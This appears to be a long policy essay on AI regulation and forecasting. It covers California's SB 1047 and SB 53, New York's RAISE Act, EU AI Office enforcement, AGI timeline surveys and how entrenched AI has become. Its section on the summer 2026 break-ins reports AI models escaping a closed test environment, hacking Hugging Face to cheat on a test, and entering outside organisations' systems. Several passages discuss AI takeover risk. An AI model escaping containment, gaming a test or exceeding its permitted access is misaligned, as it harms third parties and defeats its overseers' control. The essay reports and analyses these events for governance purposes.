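California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

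Winter and Bullock's claim that DeepSeek made the cost threshold obsolete in January 2025 depends on the figure of under $6 million for its base model. That figure comes from the company's technical report on the model, DeepSeek-V3, which counted 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. The report notes that this total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, chip purchases and the extra training that turned the base model into the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek must have spent far more than $6 million to produce R1.

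However, SB 1047 would also have left out most of these costs. It counted the computing power used to train the model, priced at market rental rates. The DeepSeek figure is therefore roughly the right one to compare with the bill's threshold, even though it is misleading as the cost of building a competitive AI company. The base model would have had to cost about eighteen times as much to reach that threshold.

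It would have failed the other test as well. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies three numbers: 6, the number of parameters the model uses at each step, and the number of word fragments in its training data. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have lowered the computing threshold without a new bill. But it could not have lowered the cost threshold, and a model had to exceed both. Winter and Bullock are therefore right that the dollar figure was the inflexible part.

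"Obsolete" still seems too strong. The bill targeted the most capable models, and leading American developers kept spending more to train them. Many of the models that Epoch AI expected to pass 10^26 calculations by 2027 would probably have exceeded the cost threshold too. Their developers would have had all the duties in the bill, and some responsibility for copies and lightly modified versions of their models.

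The bill would have missed companies that built similarly capable models some months later at much lower cost. Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto, warning that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek, but also many small American companies. California would then have had to enforce its law against a company based in Hangzhou that had already let anyone download its model.

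### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a replacement, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models or companies covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53's larger companies |
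| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
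| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The two newer laws require little extra work because, as Winter and Bullock note, leading developers were already publishing similar documents voluntarily. The laws mainly prevent a company from quietly ending publication or ignoring the commitments in its documents. Every three months or so, large developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but its special protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

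California's fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A large company might find it worthwhile to break California's law once, though it would also have to defend breaking a public promise.

SB 53 has produced few results so far. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published its commitments, which it did voluntarily before the law existed. The emergency services office will not publish its first summary of reported incidents until 2027.

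SB 53 still has a version of the weakness that Winter and Bullock found in SB 1047. The statute itself sets the threshold at 10^26 calculations, and DeepSeek-V3 would again fall far below it. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. A wrong threshold matters less than under SB 1047, because a company that falls outside SB 53 avoids only a duty to publish and report.

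### The federal reporting rule and the ban on state laws

The American government nearly adopted a similar rule. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report regularly on their safety tests and on how they protect their models from theft. According to Winter and Bullock, no affected company objected to the basic idea during the public comment period. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what the reports would cover and how often they would be due, and wanted the government to handle the reports securely.

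The rule failed because of its legal basis. President Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial production for national defence, and some conservatives thought he had stretched it too far. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the government eventually abandoned the rule. Although the rule would have been easy to correct, in Collingridge's sense, the government could also abandon it easily, and in doing so lost information the companies had been willing to provide.

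In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that would have banned the enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Winter and Bullock point out that the federal government had never blocked nearly all state laws on an emerging technology before deciding how to regulate the technology itself. The ban would itself have been an early decision that was hard to reverse, though its supporters called it a way to avoid premature regulation.

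The administration has continued to seek preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this strategy depends on judges or Congress. When Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption law or federal rules to replace state ones.

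### How quickly governments changed their rules

The first AI rules have changed much faster than OSHA's neglected standards, which seem to support opponents of early regulation in expecting bad rules to last.

| Rule | Event that led to the change | Time until the change |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Standards bodies missed their deadline in April 2025 | 15 months, to the Omnibus |
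| China's deep synthesis rules | ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Under 9 months, to the second set of rules |
| California's SB 1047 | Veto in September 2024 | 12 months, to the signing of SB 53 |
| US reporting rule | New president in January 2025 | Immediate loss of its legal basis, with no replacement |

These are favourable cases in some ways. The EU postponed duties before they applied, and SB 1047 never became law, so nobody had yet built a business around either. AI was also prominent enough then for politicians to spend time on it. An AI rule that had been in force for twenty years might be as hard to change as one of OSHA's if few people were paying attention.

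The speed of these changes doesn't prove that they were good. The EU's amendment gave it more time to finish the standards, while the American change removed a rule without testing whether it worked. But the changes do weaken the claim that misspecified AI rules inevitably do lasting damage. The more common problem so far is that governments pass rules before they have the standards, staff or legal basis to apply them.

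### Budgets, staff and access to models

Government testing offices have changed less than the rules. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one kept its funding when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and the American one continued after Trump replaced Biden. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and they concentrate more on national security. In the United States, testing staff thus lasted longer than a duty to report, even though no statute establishes CAISI.

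The British institute is the best equipped. It grew out of a taskforce that began with £100 million, and it has had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. Winter and Bullock estimate that it receives roughly ten times as much money as CAISI. They also report that governments of both parties have measured its performance partly by how many researchers it hires from leading AI companies. The institute tests models before release, sometimes jointly with CAISI. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, and both depend on agreements that the company could end.

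The European Commission's AI Office alone enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and impose fines, but its main shortage is staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people just before those powers began. Three days later, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), the Commission announced 38 more staff for the office, which would bring the unit to 74 if all of them joined it.

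Estimates of what the office needs are much higher. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. Neither figure is based on experience, since nobody had done the job before, and a member of Parliament or a group campaigning for stronger oversight may be inclined to estimate high.

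Governments struggle to hire partly because AI companies can pay far more, sometimes ten times as much or more. Winter and Bullock add that the EU hires slowly and that the AI Office faces political pressure to recruit proportionally from every member state. They describe American federal hiring as outdated and inefficient. A government could reform its hiring procedures early at little cost, and the benefit would not depend on what AI looks like in thirty years.

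A regulator with legal powers may still wait for access to a model, and one without them can have even more trouble. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, and reached an agreement in June 2026. The AI Office could not yet legally insist on access at that time. The British institute had no legal powers but got similar access earlier, probably because companies valued its tests.

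National regulatory capacity is further behind than the EU's. Member states had to name a single contact point for their AI regulators by August 2025. By March 2026 only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). National regulators will enforce most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, so the postponement of those duties to 2027 also helped governments that were not ready.

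### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of a closed environment during a test. They reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and explained that a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation.

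The EU's powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then both companies had briefed the Commission, according to Reuters (Foo, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. Whether it learned from a briefing or the blog post, the EU relied on the developer to disclose the case.

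The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they went to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. The questions covered security, including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

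On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The enforcement steps known by mid-October were requests for information, a sensible way to begin an investigation but much milder than a recall.

It is doubtful whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one as soon as the model reached Hugging Face, and a developer could answer that it never intended this. The exemption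 would be harder to rely on if the model was already on the market when it escaped.

The American states had less law to apply. New York's had not taken effect, and California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly, mainly as death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that hurt nobody probably falls outside that definition. SB 1047 might have covered it, since its safety incidents included a model acting without a user's request in a way that increased the risk of catastrophic harm. The compromise that made SB 53 acceptable to its critics thus left out at least one kind of warning that a government would want.

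No federal AI statute gave an agency the power to demand an explanation. Prosecutors had the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but it punishes intentional access to other people's computers, so it is poorly suited to a company's accidental loss of control. The federal government did have informal influence, which it had already used in 2026 to get OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict some of their models. Such measures can be fast, but they depend on the administration taking an interest in the problem and on companies being willing to cooperate.

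Britain's government testers reported an incident involving a Claude model, separate from the four that Anthropic assessed. They could detect and describe such behaviour, but they had no legal power to make a developer change its procedures. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also work by agreement with developers, so they can investigate an incident only as far as the company allows.

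Britain's specialists had no legal powers, and the EU had the powers but too few specialists. If the same incidents had happened in July 2025, the Commission could have asked questions but not compelled answers. It could compel them a year later only because legislators had begun work in 2021. The powers it used were general, so the right to demand information was useful, without amendment, in a case the drafters had not foreseen. The testing exemption may now need amending because it is based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous only when a company releases it.

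## Forecasts, surveys and signs of entrenchment in 2026

Evidence from 2026 bears on two premises of the dispute: that the most serious dangers of AI are decades away, and that AI is still easy to change. But forecasts differ by decades, and there is no agreed way to measure how entrenched AI has become.

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Long timelines are still common on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include leading AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and if so, when. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercial system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile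 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median date of 2047.

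Because the dates assume that AGI arrives this century, one has to multiply them by the 80%:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

Combining medians like this is only approximate, but it gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s, which is a long timeline even in the older sense. The early part of the range is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to wait. By the estimate given earlier from American rule-making, an agency that started from nothing in December 2026 would have binding rules in place between mid-2033 and late 2039. The same experts therefore see roughly a one in five chance that AGI arrives before the later of those dates.

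The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching at least the level of agriculture. That level is close to the definition of transformative AI, so some of them apparently expect a transformation before any system meets the institute's strict test for AGI.

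Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from anyone who wants to take part, are much earlier. In early December 2026, the pooled estimate for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The question concerns a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against questioners trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well in written and programming tests.

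The AI Futures Project, which rejected the idea of AI as a normal technology, expects rapid change even sooner. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

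Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a real difference between the two events.

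| Forecast | Event | 50% date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do any occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
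| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Simple models range from July 2027 to mid-2028 |

An AI that can replace one company's researchers might still be far from able to do every office job. But if it would quickly build its own successors, 2027 is the date that matters to a regulator. Much of the dispute over timelines is about how long the later steps would take.

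### How the forecasts have moved

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have generally moved earlier, though not steadily. Ord reproduces a chart in which the average forecast wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. The median on the Metaculus question on general AI was April 2030 when about 1,500 people had answered it. By late October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033, with the middle half of the forecast distribution between October 2028 and June 2045. By December 2026 it was back at April 2030.

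The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both ways. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 for AI that could do almost all remote jobs, but later pushed his dates back. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of very fast development.

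The November forecast depends heavily on an estimate by the evaluator METR, which judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

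The factor of 1.7 would matter even if it never grew. If transformative AI needed another 30 years of research at the old pace, it would need fewer than 18 at 1.7 times that pace. This assumes that the speed-up at one company extends to the whole field and that research is the only source of delay. If other delays account for ten of the 30 years and don't shrink, the total falls to about 22 years.

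Other people shortened their timelines after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz adds that many sceptics remain. Most of these revisions responded to the same report, so they provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests.

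Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated its speed the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

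In mathematics, for example, experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. If the chance were the same each year, 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

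Errors like these seem to justify moving a slow forecast somewhat earlier, but it is unclear how far, because progress in mathematics might be weak evidence about jobs or politics. The panel did better on METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In spring 2026 the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over 3 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

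### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree widely, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord calculated that this implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still.

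Ord's own median forecast is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He warns ministers against choosing whichever date they like best from the credible range. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, he writes, the mayor of the nearby town can't carry on as though it won't erupt.

Ord gave more reasons in an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded on 2 July. He thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, probably won't cause an explosion in ability. One uncertainty is whether progress needs only many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or rare new ideas of a kind they have not yet produced. He also found the models less reliable than they look, and expected at least one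 blatant error in an hour's conversation.

Even a superintelligent system might be slow to change the world. Ord compares it to a brilliant graduate who could get an entry-level job anywhere but has no experience of running a newspaper or a large company. Some of that experience takes time to gain because it depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as the next business cycle. He estimates the extra delay at six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

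Like slow adoption, such a lag offers little protection against misuse or loss of control. Ord's threshold is also the point at which AI could take over, and AI might reach that point well before it could competently run Apple.

The interview took place before METR's estimate and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Ord may since have changed his median. His broader argument doesn't depend on that median. In July he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he wanted both work that would be useful if it arrived the following year and work that would be useful after 2040.

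### Which dangers are still distant

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, many of his colleagues said they would worry about AI once, for example, AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or AI solved major mathematical problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) points out that these things have now happened, and objects to people who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for.

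His complaint applies to the argument for waiting, which depends on clear evidence arriving in time. If the gravest danger lies in 2056 and the events of 2026 were that evidence, governments would have thirty years' warning, far longer than they need to build an agency, but the period of waiting would be over. An advocate of further delay would have to explain why these events were not the warning, and preferably name in advance an event that would be.

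One possible answer is that the earlier tests were poor. People chose famous theorems as a warning sign because they thought proving them required general intelligence, and they may have been wrong. A computer can check a proof automatically, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the successful ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, thinks this method will extend to anything that can "definitely" be tested, including improvements to AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Ord thinks mathematics also involves choosing interesting questions and inventing new theories, and doubts that AI can yet do either. An important point of disagreement is therefore how much AI research resembles checking a proof.

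In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers self-improvement plausible now, though it seemed abstract and futuristic until recently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It distinguishes AI that helps with research from AI that reliably does most of the work of improving itself, and argues that the latter remains uncertain because AI is weak at long, complicated tasks. METR's estimate is evidence that AI's help has become substantial, but people at Anthropic still direct the work.

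Hacking by AI agents and small-scale loss of control are already happening, as the break-ins of summer 2026 showed. A larger disaster could come fairly soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurs, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and 50% by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% gives overall chances of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The experts most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

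Someone who expects advanced AI to take a long time to arrive can still believe the worst dangers are decades away. The institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

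In both rows, half of the century's risk comes after 2050. If progress is rapid, the early risk is still large in absolute terms, with a 1% chance of losing more than 800 million people by 2030. The experts answered in May and June, before several of the year's most surprising results.

AI could also take decades to replace human workers wholesale, at least in jobs that need physical skill or long experience. A permanent loss of control over AI could be decades away too, although Christiano and the AI Futures Project think it may be very close. Nobody has a good way to settle that disagreement, but a government can regulate hacking or infrastructure without settling it.

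### Whether an earlier date changes people's minds

In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. More than half of the researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

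None of these results shows that people want regulation because they think the danger is near. Someone might call AI "too fast" because of lost jobs or a new data centre nearby.

In 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used an experiment to isolate the effect of the forecast date. They divided about 2,400 American adults into four groups. Three were told that experts expected human-level AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no forecast. The forecasts made people a little more worried about their jobs, but did not much change their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. Because the policies concerned employment, the experiment does not show whether an earlier date would increase support for safety rules or a testing agency. A single paragraph about a forecast also influences people much less than a year of news about AI.

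Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about these present harms than about existential risk throughout. This counts against the fear that preparing for distant dangers would reduce public support for dealing with closer ones, though staff and legislative time may still be scarce.

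Experts' timelines are a poor guide to the policies they favor. Ord's median is twelve years away, yet he wants a moratorium on superintelligence until there is a compelling case for lifting it. Dean Ball thinks superintelligence is very likely within twenty years but opposes ambitious regulation now. Lifland and colleagues have the shortest timelines of the three and call for a pause. They disagree partly about how much governments can be trusted to do well, and a better forecast would not resolve that.

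### How entrenched AI has become

AI spread much faster than the car. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. But the number of users is a weak measure of entrenchment, because most of them could easily stop using it. Entrenchment depends more on how much people have reorganized their activities around the technology.

Capital spending is harder to reverse. Early in 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned to spend roughly $500 billion between them that year, much of it on data centres for AI. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre has to keep selling AI to pay for it. Electricity suppliers, builders and local governments also come to depend on the project.

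Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its work. In the same year, the US Census Bureau found that only about one in ten American businesses used AI to produce goods or services. McKinsey's respondents came disproportionately from larger companies, and they could answer yes even if only one team used a chatbot. Neither figure measures how many businesses would struggle without AI.

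AI companies may be among the most dependent on AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. People tend to overestimate such effects, and a METR study found a speed-up of only 4 to 20%, although METR thought its figures were too low. Anthropic's revenue had also grown about tenfold a year for several years, so its customers probably get something they would be reluctant to give up.

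The AI industry has started to defend its position in elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with commitments of more than $100 million. It opposes state regulation it considers burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. The industry is therefore funding both sides, though so far more of the money has backed lighter rules.

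### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in computer files. If a company keeps the files on its own servers, customers use the model through those servers, and the company can change it, add safeguards or switch it off. If the company publishes the files, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own hardware. The company can take down the original, but it cannot find or delete the copies. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copies, often cheaply.

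In Collingridge's terms, the control cost is effectively infinite because no amount of money can buy the remedy. The error cost depends on what the model can do. A published model that is harmless today will still be harmless in ten years unless people find new uses for it, and defenders can study it and prepare. But if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can do so for as long as anybody keeps a copy.

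A government can still make the largest models harder to use by controlling chips and hosting services, because those models need expensive equipment. These controls become less effective as chips improve and developers make models more efficient. Downloadable models are only about half a year behind the leading models in hacking ability, so a government has little time to decide whether a new capability is safe to publish.

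Open release has benefits too, including cheaper research and less dependence on a few companies, so its irreversibility doesn't settle whether governments should allow it. But it does change the consequences of waiting for evidence, because a late rule on open weights applies only to future models, while a late rule can still fix most chatbots for children.

### Signs that people can still change course

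New York City and Los Angeles, which have the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, Education Week reported. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. Officials acted even though millions of young people had already used AI for schoolwork. School boards can easily lift the bans if they prove mistaken. The bans have little effect on what students do at home and none on how companies build AI.

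A settlement or judgment in a lawsuit might force an AI company to change its product's design without a new statute. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Florida had sued the company in June. But courts are slow and usually act after somebody has been hurt, so litigation suits harms that happen often and to identifiable people.

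The federal government moved faster when it was worried about hacking. On 12 June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Two days earlier, the institute had finished asking experts when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The June order did not count as such a restriction because the models were already on the market, but it showed that a government can restrict a commercial model after release if the developer still holds the weights.

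Stopping one company is much easier than slowing all of them. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown might be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, citing competition with China.

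Under those treaties, states did undo an expensive commitment. Ord told Wiblin that after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, they sawed aircraft in half and left the pieces where the other side's surveillance could see them. Ord suggests that rivals could one day destroy matching numbers of AI chips. That seems very unlikely at present, and he admits that nobody may find a reliable way to verify such a deal, but he thinks people have dismissed the possibility after too little work on it.

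Public opinion is another reason to doubt that control only gets harder. Ord had imagined strong public feeling about AI by 2035, but by October 2026 a large majority of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become an issue in that autumn's election campaigns. The spending that entrenches AI can also create opponents, particularly among people who live near the data centres.

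### Entrenchment of systems nobody has built

Today's chatbots are already somewhat entrenched, but the most dangerous systems may not exist yet. If those systems work on different principles, governments might partly regain the chance to regulate a young technology before many people depend on it. But the same companies might also adopt the new technique within months and run it in the same data centers for the same customers.

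The arrival of large language models gives some idea of what carries over when AI techniques change. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and it ran on graphics chips that researchers had already adopted for earlier neural networks. Google and Nvidia remained central to the industry, but OpenAI, then a small laboratory, became one of its leaders, and Anthropic was not founded until 2021. The new technique therefore changed which companies were ahead, but the existing hardware remained useful.

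| What exists now | If a new technique replaces today's models |
|---|---|
| Buildings and power connections | Would mostly remain useful, since they last for decades |
| Chips | Would wear out or become obsolete within several years anyway |
| Companies, investors and lobbyists | Would mostly remain, unless a financial crash removed some of them |
| Customers and working habits | Would probably move to the new systems quickly |
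| Published weights | Would still exist, but matter less |
| Tests and technical rules | Might no longer fit |
| Knowledge of the risks | Would carry over only in part |

The comparison suggests that a long timeline may not restore easy control. The things that make AI hard to regulate are likely to outlast the tests and knowledge that would help a regulator. Collingridge's early stage might never return, and governments could instead face ignorance and entrenchment at the same time.

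A crash could make the AI industry easier to regulate. Ord notes that if an investment bubble burst, it might eliminate today's leading AI companies before 2035. The industry would then be weaker and have fewer political allies for a few years, though governments might also lose interest in regulating it. The data centres would remain, probably at a lower price, for anyone who wanted to start again.

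A long pause in development would have a similarly uncertain effect. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that chips could accumulate during a pause, leaving many developers just below the permitted limit and ready to race as soon as the pause ended. But he thinks people might get used to the pause and investors might stop investing in what it forbids, which would make it easier to maintain. Restrictions on the few companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment could slow the accumulation. Unlike a rule about language models, these restrictions would still apply if the next technique used the same kind of chip.
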